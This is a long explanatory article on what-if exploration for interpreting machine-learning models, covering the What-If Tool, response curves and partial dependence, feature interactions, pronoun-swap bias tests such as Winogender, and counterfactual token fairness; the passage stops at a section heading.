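# What-If Exploration: Explaining a Model by Changing Its Inputs and Watching Its Predictions

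## What it means to explain a model by asking what if

What-if exploration is a way of explaining a trained machine-learning model in which a person changes part of an input, runs the model again and compares the two predictions. For example, a bank might use a model to screen loan applications, and the model might reject an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. To see how much income mattered, a loan officer can copy the application, change only the income to £40,000 and run the model again. If the prediction is much better, a higher income would have made a big difference for this applicant. If the prediction hardly changes, the officer can try changing the applicant's debts next.

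Some vocabulary makes this exact. A model, for present purposes, is a function f that a computer has fitted to past cases and that turns the description of a new case into a prediction. The items in the description, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, are its features. Many models produce a prediction score, here a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for applicants who look like better risks. The bank turns the score into a decision with a decision threshold: it approves at 0.50 or above and refuses below. The original application is the base input, x. An edit is a chosen change to one or more features of the base input, with the rest held fixed, and it produces an edited input, x′. The response is the score on the edited input minus the score on the original:

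response = f(x′) − f(x)

Where the model's score is available, it is more informative than the bank's decision. Suppose the model gives the applicant a score of 0.38 and the copy with an income of £40,000 a score of 0.47. The response is +0.09, and the bank would still refuse. At £45,000 the score reaches 0.51 and the bank would approve, though the last £5,000 added only 0.04. Somebody who saw only the decisions would think the whole effect of income came between £40,000 and £45,000, but most of the increase came below £40,000.

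The officer needs only black-box access for this, which means being able to submit inputs and see outputs but not the model's internals. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, the paper on Google's software of that name, point out that practitioners cannot always see the internals, and that a tool that ignores them works with almost any model. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, suggest that this approach may also avoid the trade-off many people expect between accuracy and interpretability, since a person who learns enough from inputs and outputs can keep the most accurate model, however complex it is. They offer two of their own systems as anecdotal evidence.

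A response of +0.09 is a fact about the model. It isn't evidence that a pay rise would make this applicant more likely to repay, because the model may have learned something false about income.

### How it differs from other ways of examining a model

One way to tell explanation methods apart is by the question each answers. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers at IBM about explaining AI products. They drew up a bank of nine kinds of question a user might ask, building on an earlier list Lim and Dey had collected from members of the public. "What if" is one of the nine. "How to be that", "Why" and "Performance" are separate entries, and they correspond to the three methods readers most easily confuse with what-if exploration.

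A counterfactual explanation answers "How to be that" by starting from the desired result. The officer specifies approval, and a search procedure looks for a small edit that produces it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. The account of Wachter's research in REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, gives the standard example of a bank that refuses a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant learns the threshold without having to guess. In what-if exploration, the person chooses the edit and sees whether and how the prediction changes.

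The word "counterfactual" is confusing here. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by PAIR, the Google research group behind the tool, defines a counterfactual as the most similar case in the loaded data that the model classifies differently. For a rejected applicant, that is another real applicant whom the model would approve, and who may differ in age, job and debts all at once. The comparison can be informative, but it does not isolate the effect of any one difference. Wexler and colleagues warn that their usage also differs from that of Judea Pearl, who uses the word in his work on causation for claims about what would have happened in the world.

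The usual answer to the "Why" question is a feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. For the applicant above, the numbers might be −0.14 for income, −0.08 for existing debt and +0.05 for years in the job, against an average score of 0.55. In this style of attribution, the numbers add up to the gap between the average and the applicant's 0.38. Liao and colleagues describe feature attributions as among the most popular ways to explain a prediction. Attributions divide up a score the model has already given, so the officer cannot work out from the −0.14 what the score would be at an income of £40,000. Users can combine the two methods in the What-If Tool, which displays attributions if they supply them.

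Accuracy testing takes the bank's records of, say, 1,000 past borrowers and counts how often the model's prediction matched what the borrower went on to do. An edited application has no true outcome, because nobody with exactly that application ever borrowed the money. The officer therefore cannot mark the second prediction right or wrong, and can only compare how the model responded to the edit with how a sensible model should respond. This makes the method depend heavily on the officer's own expectations.

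What-if exploration can help people notice faults that an accuracy figure doesn't show. In one of Wexler and colleagues' case studies, a software engineer was comparing two models that predicted a health measurement from an earlier reading. The older model's error figures were reasonable, but the code that prepared its data had swapped the first and last readings in both the training and test sets. As the engineer put it, the model "was just solving a different problem." The engineer found the bug by looking at individual predictions and plotting the data, not by editing an input, so the case is stronger evidence against relying on accuracy alone than for asking what-if questions.

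One can also ask what-if questions using a stand-in, such as a small decision tree that imitates the model. Liao and colleagues caution that such an approximation may not cover every case. What-if exploration runs the model itself on the edited input, so the result is exactly what the model predicts for that input.

### One prediction or the whole model

The officer's experiment explains one prediction, so researchers call it a local explanation. The officer can't use it to draw conclusions about the next applicant, whose debts may be so large that an extra £10,000 of income makes no difference to the score. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all the cases it is likely to be used on.

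What-if edits can serve both purposes. To move from one to the other, the officer sets every applicant's income in a data set to £40,000, leaves their other features unchanged, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. Repeating this at £45,000, £50,000 and so on gives the partial dependence of the score on income. The result is global in the sense that everybody in the data contributes to it, but the average can be flat when half the applicants gain from an edit and the other half lose. Wexler and colleagues therefore offer the plot for a single case alongside the averaged one, so users can check whether a relationship that holds for one person holds for the data as a whole.

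### From spreadsheets to Prospector

What-if exploration began outside machine learning. Economists, engineers and climate scientists have long used sensitivity analysis to study how much of the uncertainty in a mathematical model's output comes from each input. In the simplest version, the analyst changes one input from its baseline value, records the change in the output, and restores the input before moving on to the next. Spreadsheets brought the same practice into offices. When a manager changes the interest rate in one cell, every formula that depends on it recalculates. A command such as Excel's Goal Seek works in the other direction and finds the input that yields a chosen total. The manager can also click on a cell and read its formula. A model with thousands of fitted numbers has no formula that can be read so easily, so explaining it depends more on changing its inputs.

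Prospector, which Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) built for data scientists and describe in *Interacting with Predictions*, was an early system that applied this approach to learned models. They complained that analysts often had only a rough estimate of a feature's importance, condensed into one number. Prospector showed a patient's record as a column of sliders. Dragging a slider changed that feature's value and immediately updated the predicted risk of disease. Analysts could set the sliders to any permitted values, so they could create what Krause, Perer and Bertini call a "fictional" patient, one who appears in neither the training data nor the test data.

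Prospector also drew partial dependence plots, and one of them showed that a model had picked up an artifact of data preparation. The analysts expected the model's risk score to rise with blood glucose, but the plot had a valley at the average glucose value. Many patients had no glucose reading, and these gaps had been filled with the average, so records with that value held little information about patients' real glucose.

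### What Google built, and for whom

Google released the What-If Tool on 11 September 2018. Wexler (2018) explains in the launch post, *The What-If Tool*, that Google built it because practitioners often had to write "custom, one-off code" for a specific model to test a what-if scenario, which was slow and shut out people who do not program. The tool ran inside TensorBoard, the visual dashboard of Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow. A user gave it a model and a data set, clicked on a case, changed a value and ran the prediction again.

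The team had hoped to reach a wide public, including data journalists, activists and civil society groups, but narrowed the audience after testing. Using the tool required a trained model and a data set, and few activists have either. The new audience was people with some experience of machine learning: computer science students, data scientists, product managers and practitioners. The method is simple enough to describe in one sentence, but people still needed a model to use it, and no interface could remove that requirement.

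The design came out of 15 months of studies. Four teams and eight individuals at Google who were already building models took part. They first loaded their own model and data into a bare prototype, then talked aloud while exploring it, then used it in their daily work for two to three weeks and were interviewed. After the release, five novices brought their own data to a workshop, and more than 70 people attended a public workshop at Harvard.

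The prototype did one thing, which was to let a user edit a case and rerun the prediction without writing code. What participants asked for went well beyond that. Wexler and colleagues boiled the requests down to five needs:

- testing many hypotheses with little code;
- understanding the model through visualisations;
- trying hypothetical cases without access to the model's internals;
- checking performance on subgroups that combine several features, such as sex and race;
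- comparing possible improvements across several models.

The finished tool has one tab for editing cases, another for performance and fairness, and a third that summarises the data. Many participants had not seen partial dependence plots or counterfactuals before, so the team added extensive documentation to the interface. In an early version, moving the decision threshold instantly rearranged every case on the screen, a live link that designers usually recommend. Users found the constant motion confusing, so the team replaced it with plain tables of errors and a steadier chart.

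These studies tested whether people could use the tool and what they missed in it. They did not compare people with and without the tool, so they cannot establish that editing inputs improves anyone's understanding. The paper's better evidence is a bug that a researcher at a large technology company found with the tool. The researcher loaded 2,000 cases and a model already in production, edited values by hand for a while, and then turned to the plots. The line for one feature, which the researcher had expected to matter a good deal, was flat in every case. A bug that had gone unnoticed for some time was keeping that feature from reaching the model in live use.

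The What-If Tool is now nearly dormant. RepositoryStats, a site that tracks software projects, dates its latest release, version 1.8.1, to 12 October 2021 and counted six code changes between January 2022 and February 2025. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still listed 1.8.1 as the current version in November 2026. Anyone can install it, but TensorBoard's release notes describe the plugin as "unsupported" and direct users to a successor, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*. LIT began as a tool for language models and now accepts text, images and tables. It also lets users edit inputs by hand, and a small team was still developing it in March 2026.

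### How researchers classify what-if analysis now

The practice goes by so many names that it can be hard to tell when two systems do the same thing. *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 141 papers on interactive data analysis from 2014 to 2024, set aside seven surveys and analyzed the other 134. It identifies five kinds of analysis, each described by what the user does and what the system does.

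| Kind of analysis | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity | The user changes input values; the system reruns the model | 49.25% |
| Model parameter sensitivity | The user changes settings inside the model; the system reruns it | 18.66% |
| Goal seek | The user states a desired output and any limits; the system searches for inputs | 17.16% |
| Variable importance | The system computes how much each feature counts, or the user reweights features and the system retrains the model | 19.40% |
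| Scenario comparison | The system generates several scenarios; the user compares them | 19.40% |

What-if exploration, as defined above, is input sensitivity, while counterfactual explanations fall under goal seek. The What-If Tool appears in two rows because it has both a case editor and a counterfactual finder. These work on the same data and model but differ in what the user specifies and what the system returns.

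Input sensitivity is by far the most common kind, but that is weak evidence that it is useful. Gathani and colleagues suspect that researchers favour it partly because it is easy to build and to test in a controlled study. The papers they reviewed also come from visual analytics and human-computer interaction, and the proportions could be quite different in operations research or business software.

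Most of the systems that Gathani and colleagues examined support only a single step, in which the user takes one action and gets one reply. A loan officer might well want to take two steps, first finding an income at which the bank would approve the loan, then varying the debts from that new starting point to see how easily the approval would be lost. None of the systems supports this sequence as one process, so the officer would have to carry the numbers over by hand.

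## Changing one number and reading the response

In tabular data, each row is a case and each column is a feature, so the smallest edit is a change to one cell. Wexler and colleagues demonstrate this on records from the 1994 US census. Each record describes a person using 14 features, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and a model predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model gives a score from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of high income.

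They tested two models on 500 of these records. One was a neural network, a flexible kind of model that can learn irregular relationships. The other was a linear model, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. They then picked a person on whom the two disagreed: the linear model predicted a high income and the network a low one. This person had reported a capital gain, meaning a profit from selling assets such as shares, of $3,411. Finding out how much that figure mattered to the network takes four steps:

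1. Select the record and note the network's score, which is 0.336.
2. Change the capital gain from 3,411 to 20,000 and leave every other cell alone.
3. Run the network on the edited record. The new score is 0.991.
4. Subtract the old score from the new one. The response is +0.655.

The edit moves the score far past the threshold, so the network now predicts a high income, as the linear model did both before and after the edit.

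A much smaller response can also change the prediction. In PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a tutorial for the What-If Tool, a linear model gives a person aged 42 a score of 0.472. Changing the age to 48 raises the score to 0.510, which switches the prediction from low income to high. This response of +0.038 is about a seventeenth of the response to the capital-gain edit.

Commercial software follows the same steps. Dataiku's *What if? analysis* describes a simulator in which analysts set values with sliders and menus, read the new prediction and compare several edited records side by side. They can also blank out a feature to see what the model would predict if the value were missing.

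### From one edit to a response curve

Wexler and colleagues also used the tool to find the most similar person whom the network did classify as a high earner. That person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had reported a capital gain of zero. The network therefore predicted high income both with a much larger gain and with none, so the +0.655 doesn't show that it simply gives higher scores to people with larger capital gains. Because the two people also differ in age and working hours, finding the effect of the gain requires varying it alone, over its whole range.

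Take a base input x, a feature j and a value z. Write x[j → z] for a copy of x in which feature j has the value z and everything else stays as it was. The response curve of feature j for this base input is

h(z) = f(x[j → z])

To draw it, the user chooses a grid of values for z, usually from the smallest to the largest in the data, and runs the model once for each. Plotting the predictions gives a line, with a dot at the person's actual value. The response to any edit of z is the difference in height between two points on the line, so the response to the census edit above is h(20,000) − h(3,411) = 0.655.

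The curve has two other names. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) called it an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of a textbook by Biecek and Burzykowski, calls it a ceteris-paribus profile, from the Latin for "other things held constant". Dandl, Biecek and colleagues treat the two as the same in *Model Interpretation*.

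As capital gains increase, the linear model's score only rises, but the network's score is high at a gain of zero, low at small gains and high again at large ones. A gain of $3,411 lies in this dip, so the network's score goes up whether the gain is raised or lowered, which explains the puzzle.

Wexler and colleagues think the network has learned more or less to ignore zeros, because about 90% of the people in the data report a gain of exactly zero. The other features then decide the score, and for this person they point to a high income. A small gain does carry information, presumably because most people in the training data who reported one earned less than $50,000. In their text, Wexler and colleagues describe a zero gain as indicative of high income, but in the caption to their plot they describe it as not necessarily indicative of either outcome. The caption is the safer reading, because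 zero can hardly be a general sign of high income when nine people in ten report it and most people in the data have low incomes.

A coarse grid can miss a dip like this one. By default, the What-If Tool computes the curve at ten equally spaced values. Capital gains in the census data run up to about $100,000, so the first two values would be zero and roughly $11,100. The dip lies between them, so a straight line connecting them would miss it. Users can set a narrower range. The software that accompanies *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* uses 101 values by default, which would put the points about $1,000 apart but require ten times as many runs of the model.

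A categorical feature has no curve to plot, so the user runs the model once per category and compares the predictions. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* does this for a 47-year-old man travelling first class on the Titanic, whom one model gives a 0.246 chance of survival. The prediction falls to 0.054 if he is moved to second class, to 0.100 in third class, and to about 0.1 if he is made a member of the restaurant staff or engineering crew. It rises to 0.454 if he is made a member of the deck crew, though the training data probably didn't include a deckhand who had bought a ticket. An analyst who tried only second class would have concluded that first class gave him the highest predicted chance of survival.

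As with single edits, the user has to judge whether a curve makes sense. The age curve for PAIR's linear model keeps rising from 17 to 72. PAIR points out that incomes tend to fall after retirement, but a linear model can't represent a rise followed by a fall. The curve accurately shows how the model behaves, and anyone who knows about pensions can see where the model is wrong.

### Averaging many curves

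A response curve belongs to one base input. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed a summary for a whole data set, the partial dependence that the loan officer computed by giving every applicant the same income. For a data set of n records x₁ to xₙ, the partial dependence on feature j at the value z is

PD(z) = (1/n) × [f(x₁[j → z]) + f(x₂[j → z]) + … + f(xₙ[j → z])]

Each term in the brackets is a point on one record's response curve. Partial dependence is therefore the average of all the records' curves, as Goldstein and colleagues point out. Computing it for 500 records and ten grid values takes 5,000 runs of the model.

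The What-If Tool uses the name "partial dependence plot" for both a selected record's response curve and the average curve. To see the average, the user has to switch to the "global partial dependence plot". In most other software and papers, "partial dependence" on its own means the average, so people who move between tools can easily mistake one person's curve for a summary of the whole data set.

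The average is a good summary when the curves are parallel, because it then has the same shape as each of them. Dandl and colleagues, for example, trained a model on German credit records and plotted each applicant's predicted creditworthiness against the amount of the loan. The curves start at different heights, but nearly all of them fall gradually up to about 10,000 marks and then level off, so the average shows how the prediction changes with loan amount for almost every applicant.

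Friedman recommended the average only where a feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the records are split evenly between groups A and B. The score rises with a slope of +1 in group A and falls with a slope of −1 in group B.

| Value of the feature | Score in group A | Score in group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
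| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average is flat, yet moving the feature from one end to the other completely reverses the score of every single record.

Goldstein and colleagues tested this on a trained model. They generated 1,000 cases from the formula

Y = 0.2·X₁ − 5·X₂ + 10·X₂·[1 if X₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + noise

where each X is a random number between −1 and 1. When X₃ is negative, Y falls with X₂ at a slope of −5. When X₃ is zero or more, the slope is −5 + 10 = +5. The two situations are equally common, so the average slope is zero, and the partial dependence plot of the model they trained suggested that X₂ had no meaningful effect. The individual curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling. The average for X₃ was flat as well, since crossing zero raises Y for cases with a positive X₂ and lowers it for the rest.

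Ranking features by how much their average curves move can therefore be misleading. In the formula, only X₁ has an average curve with any slope, yet X₁ hardly matters. Some analysts rank features this way, and *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, warns that such a ranking ignores features that work mainly in combination with others.

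Effects cancelled out in the same way in a model of real patients. Goldstein and colleagues took data on 156 people from a clinical trial, treated with either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, and trained a model to predict how depressed each would be after 15 weeks. They then had the model predict each patient's outcome under the other treatment. On average, switching treatments made no difference to the predictions. For individual patients, the predicted effect ranged from three points better to three points worse on the Hamilton scale of depression, almost a fifth of the range of scores in the trial. The model mostly predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

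A flexible model trained on 156 people could have picked up that pattern from noise. To check, Goldstein and colleagues created 19 artificial data sets in which the treatment had the same effect on everybody, trained a model on each, and placed the real plot among the 19 artificial ones. They judged the real plot clearly identifiable, and a viewer who was guessing would find it one time in 20. When they ran the same test on a model of wine quality, in which the effect of acidity seemed to depend on alcohol content, the real plot was easy to confuse with an artificial one. Individual curves that point in different directions describe how the model behaves, but they may not reflect anything in the world.

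The usual remedy is to plot the individual curves that make up the average. In 2001, Friedman suggested comparing the average with a few single-record curves. Dandl and colleagues recommend always plotting both, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, contains similar advice. Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare by eye, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them all to start from the same point, which makes differences in direction easy to see.

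The curves show that an effect differs between people, but not which other feature is responsible. One way to find out is to split the data by a feature that might be and average the curves in each group. *Partial-dependence Profiles*, another chapter by Biecek and Burzykowski, splits the Titanic data by sex to examine the effect of age on predicted survival. The women's average changes much less with age than the men's, so the effect of age in this model depends on sex.

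### When two features act together

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines two features as interacting when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If two features don't interact, the model's prediction is a sum of two parts, one that does not involve the first feature and one that does not involve the second. The effects of changing each feature separately then add up, so the officer who knows what a higher income does and what a lower debt does also knows what they do together.

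Interactions break this rule, and even a simple lending policy can produce one. Suppose a model approves a loan only if income is at least £50,000 and debt is at most £10,000. An applicant has an income of £40,000 and a debt of £15,000.

| Edit | Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | Refused |
| Income only | 50 | 15 | Refused |
| Debt only | 40 | 10 | Refused |
| Both | 50 | 10 | Approved |

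An officer who changes income and debt one at a time, restoring the application after each edit, will see no response to either and may well conclude that neither matters for this applicant. In fact, they are the only inputs that matter. Sweeping income through its whole range doesn't reveal this, because with the debt at 15 the prediction is a refusal at every income from zero to a million, and the response curve is flat.

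If the officer leaves the first edit in place before making the second, the model does approve, but whichever feature was changed last seems to have caused the approval. Raising the income first gives a response of zero, and then lowering the debt gives an approval, so the debt looks decisive. If the officer lowers the debt first, the income looks decisive instead.

To measure the interaction, write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal and combine all four predictions:

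interaction = f(both edits) − f(income only) − f(debt only) + f(no edit)

Here that is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The response to the joint edit is also 1, and the separate responses are both 0, so the interaction accounts for the entire joint response. *Woodelf++* (2026), a paper on computing partial dependence faster, generalizes this sum to any number of features, averaged over a data set.

The opposite mistake is possible when either of two conditions is enough. Suppose the model approves anyone who has a guarantor or savings of at least £20,000, and the applicant has both. Removing either the guarantor or the savings changes nothing, but removing both leads to a refusal. The interaction is now 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Someone who tried only the separate edits could conclude that the model uses neither fact, even though the approval depends entirely on those two facts.

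Neural networks can behave like this too. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network with two inputs. When both inputs are 1, the output is at its maximum, and setting either input to 0 leaves it unchanged. Very small changes to the inputs have no effect either. Methods that change one input at a time can therefore underestimate how much a model relies on inputs that can substitute for each other.

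Most models have no such sharp rules, and their interactions are a matter of degree. Friedman trained a model on 13,317 garnets to predict how much titanium each contained from the rest of its chemistry and the geological setting where it was found. The two most influential features were gallium and zirconium. When either was at its lowest, changing the other barely affected the prediction, and the effect grew as the first increased. An analyst whose base input was a garnet with hardly any zirconium would have thought gallium unimportant. Interactions of some kind probably exist in the garnets themselves. On new garnets, a version of the model that could only add up separate effects had 0.57 of the error from always guessing the same value, compared with 0.43 for a version that allowed interactions.

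Friedman and Popescu also offer a way to measure how strongly two features interact across a data set. One computes the partial dependence on the pair jointly, by setting both features at once, and the partial dependence on each alone, and shifts all three to have an average of zero. The measure is

H² = sum of [PD(both) − PD(first) − PD(second)]² ÷ sum of [PD(both)]²

where the sums run over the records. It is the share of the variation in the joint effect that the two separate effects fail to capture. If a quarter of all applicants fall into each of the four rows of the lending table, H² is 1/3, so the separate averages do pick up two thirds of what income and debt do together. In the earlier example with slopes of +1 and −1, take the feature and the group as the pair. If the feature's values are spread evenly in both groups, neither average moves at all and H² is 1.

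Because H² is a proportion, it can be large even when an interaction has little influence on the predictions. Friedman and Popescu also warn that a model trained on closely correlated features can contain interactions that are absent from the process it is meant to describe. The analyst must also choose which pair of features to test, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead measures how widely a single feature's effects vary between records, which doesn't require choosing a pair. A large value indicates that the feature interacts with at least one other, and the analyst can then look for which.

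### Reading a flat curve

A flat response curve for one applicant is weak evidence that the model ignores a feature. Flat curves for many applicants who differ in other ways are much stronger evidence, because an interaction could explain them only if every applicant happened to have values that removed the feature's effect.

The researcher who used the What-If Tool to find a bug saw that one feature's curve was flat for every record inspected. These individual curves were better evidence than a flat average, which can result from opposite effects across records cancelling out.

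The guess was right. The code that supplied the model with live data was not passing the feature on. Engineers use the term "training-serving skew" for this kind of mismatch between training and live use. The researcher probably found the fault because they were testing the production model. A copy that received its data another way might have produced normal curves. The researcher still had to read the code to confirm the cause, because a model that had learned to give the feature no weight would also have produced flat curves.

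## Changing words: pronouns, names and deleted phrases

Edits to text are harder to specify than edits to a table, such as changing income from 30,000 to 40,000. The words around an edited word may depend on it for their grammar or meaning, so one change can force others, and the user has to decide which of them belong to the edit. Words also don't run from low to high, so the user has to choose each replacement separately and can't draw a response curve over a range of values.

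Even the effect of deleting a word can be hard to interpret. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) test whether a model that rates film reviews as positive or negative really handles negation. The model had correctly classified all 56 test sentences containing "not". When they deleted "not" from the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the prediction became strongly positive. When they instead kept "not" and changed "ultimate" to "worst", the prediction became mildly positive. Deleting "not" raises the score of "not the ultimate" but would presumably lower the score of "not the worst". Its effect depends on the words around it, and such interactions are common in ordinary language.

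Images are harder still, because changing a single pixel is rarely informative. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, asks whether a model that labels a photograph "cow" has recognised the animal's body or the grassland behind it. One could replace the grass with a beach and run the model again. But the input has no "grass" feature, so a person or another program must mark which pixels are grass. Painting them grey produces a picture unlike any photograph, and generating a new background may alter the light on the cow or the outline of its legs. Any of these side effects could lower the model's score for "cow".

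### Swapping a pronoun

A coreference model decides whom or what a pronoun refers to. Suppose it reads this sentence:

*The engineer told the client that he needed another week to finish the drawings.*

"He" refers to the engineer, since engineers make the drawings, and replacing "he" with "she" doesn't change that. If the model gives the engineer a probability of 0.90 with "he" and 0.60 with "she", the response is −0.30, and the pronoun has affected the prediction even though the rest of the sentence already determines the answer. For a nurse, one might expect the probability to drop when "he" replaces "she".

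"He" and "she" are easy to swap because they do the same grammatical job and take the same verbs. Other forms are harder. In "The nurse finished her shift before the doctor called her", the first "her" has to become "his" and the second "him". A program that always chose "his" would end the sentence with "called his".

Programs that replace "her" have several ways of choosing between "him" and "his". *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) uses software that labels each word's part of speech. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses the neighbouring words. If "gave" comes just before "her", or "tomorrow" just after it, the program chooses "him"; otherwise it chooses "his". These rules still fail on some rare constructions. The same program swaps "black" and "white" to test for racial bias, so it also needs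 a list of phrases to leave unchanged, such as "White House" and "white wine".

A swap can also break agreement elsewhere in the text. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that a hand check of 500 automatically swapped sentences found 22 that were wrong, mostly because a pronoun no longer matched a name. In Spanish, the word for an engineer is *ingeniero* for a man and *ingeniera* for a woman, so *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) swaps the pronoun and the occupation together. Irregular plurals can cause errors in English. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026) describes software for swapping gender in classic novels. A prototype formed plurals by adding "s" and produced "mans", and the software ended up needing more than 930 word mappings.

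Some researchers now use a language model to make these changes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) instructs a model to swap every sign of a patient's sex in a medical text, including shorthand such as "28F", and to keep all other medical content exactly as written. A language model can handle irregular grammar, but someone has to check that it changed nothing else.

A swap that keeps a sentence grammatical may still change how familiar the text is to the model. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) note in *WinoPron* that "him" appears about half as often as "he" or "his" in large collections of training text. All the models they tested did worse on object pronouns such as "him" and "them". One of the best models resolved 94.3% of subject pronouns correctly but only 81.9% of object pronouns. With "xe", a rare gender-neutral pronoun, two specialised coreference systems scored far below chance.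 If replacing "he" with "xe" changes a model's prediction a lot, the reason may be that "xe" was rare in its training text.

### Winogender sentence pairs

One sentence about an engineer can't show whether a model has a general tendency. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced a standard set of such sentences, called Winogender schemas. The set covers 60 occupations with two templates each. The pronoun refers to the worker in one template and to somebody else in the other. In one pair, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late" or "even though she was already dead". Using three different pronouns in each template, and describing the other person either specifically or as "someone", gives 720 sentences.

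The test works only if the right answer stays the same when the pronoun changes, so Rudinger and colleagues checked this with human readers. Ten people answered each sentence, and 94.9% of the 7,200 answers matched the intended ones. The majority gave the intended answer for 718 of the 720 sentences.

They then tested three coreference systems. The pronoun refers to the worker in half the sentences, so a perfect system would have 50% in each of the last three columns.

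| System | Pairs resolved differently with "he" and "she" | Masculine pronoun matched to worker | Feminine pronoun matched to worker | Neutral pronoun matched to worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 68% | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical model | 28% | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural network | 13% | 87% | 80% | 36% |

The systems' preferences partly followed the labour market and sometimes exaggerated its gender imbalance. About 38.5% of American managers were women, but none of the systems ever matched a feminine pronoun to "manager". All three systems predate modern language models, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the design is still in use.

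Gautam and colleagues found faults in the original set of 120 templates. Of these, 89 used subject pronouns and only four used object pronouns, though the original analysis treated all forms as equivalent. About 17% of the templates had to be reworded to work with "they", since "he was" becomes "they were". The corrected set has 120 templates for each grammatical form, and the systems they tested scored on average about ten points lower on it than on the original.

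### The Language Interpretability Tool

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), the What-If Tool's successor, lets a user edit a text and compare the edited version with the original side by side. It can also generate edits automatically.

Tenney and colleagues tested a coreference model on the Winogender sentences. They compared single pairs that differed only in the pronoun, then used the tool's statistics to see how common the errors were. When the pronoun referred to a worker in an occupation where fewer than a quarter of workers were women, the model resolved 83% of masculine pronouns correctly but 37.5% of feminine ones. Editing one sentence can suggest where to look for such a difference, but can't establish it.

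In December 2022, Wang announced the tool's present name in *LIT v0.5 Release*, replacing *Language* with *Learning*. Google publishes a guide, *Using LIT with Gemma*, to debugging prompts for its Gemma language models. New versions of LIT have become rare. The latest release, 1.3.1, was almost two years old in December 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' tracking page, *lit-nlp*, but people still downloaded the package about 6,600 times in a month.

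### Counterfactual token fairness

Many text models give a score, and the change in that score is a finer measure than a count of changed answers. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) studied models that score online comments for toxicity, meaning how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. The original model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Words like "gay" are relatively common in comments that people label toxic, so a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

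Their measure starts from a list of identity words. For a comment x that contains one, they make an edited copy x′ for each of the other words on the list and average the size of the responses:

gap(x) = average of |f(x′) − f(x)| over all the edited copies

A model satisfies counterfactual token fairness if no single token change shifts its prediction by more than a chosen tolerance. A token is a word or other unit of text that the model reads. The scores below illustrate the gap between predictions.

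| Sentence | Original model | Identity words masked | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

With only these five words on the list, the original model's gap for the first sentence is (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) ÷ 4 = 0.78. The formula ignores the direction of each response, so a rise and a fall can't cancel out as they can in partial dependence. For the same reason, the gap doesn't show which group gets the worse scores.

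On short, non-toxic comments from an internet forum, the original model had an average gap of 0.140 across 35 identity words. Garg and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding swapped copies of comments to the training data reduced the gap only to 0.127. Replacing every listed word with the same placeholder necessarily reduced it to zero. Penalising the model during training for changing its predictions when words were swapped reduced the gap to 0.002. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

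The models had mostly learned to treat the listed words alike, and the improvement carried over poorly to identity words left out of training. On those words, the gap was 0.091 for the original model, 0.090 with masking and 0.076 with the penalty. A model can also have a gap of zero and still predict badly. The masked model gave four of the harmless sentences in the table a score of 0.61, which counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5.

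Some pairs *should* get different scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so scoring them equally is a mistake. Garg and colleagues call these pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and they focused on non-toxic comments because they expected fewer such pairs among them. The penalised model missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and one researcher judged 27 of those to be asymmetric.

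### A swap in emergency medicine

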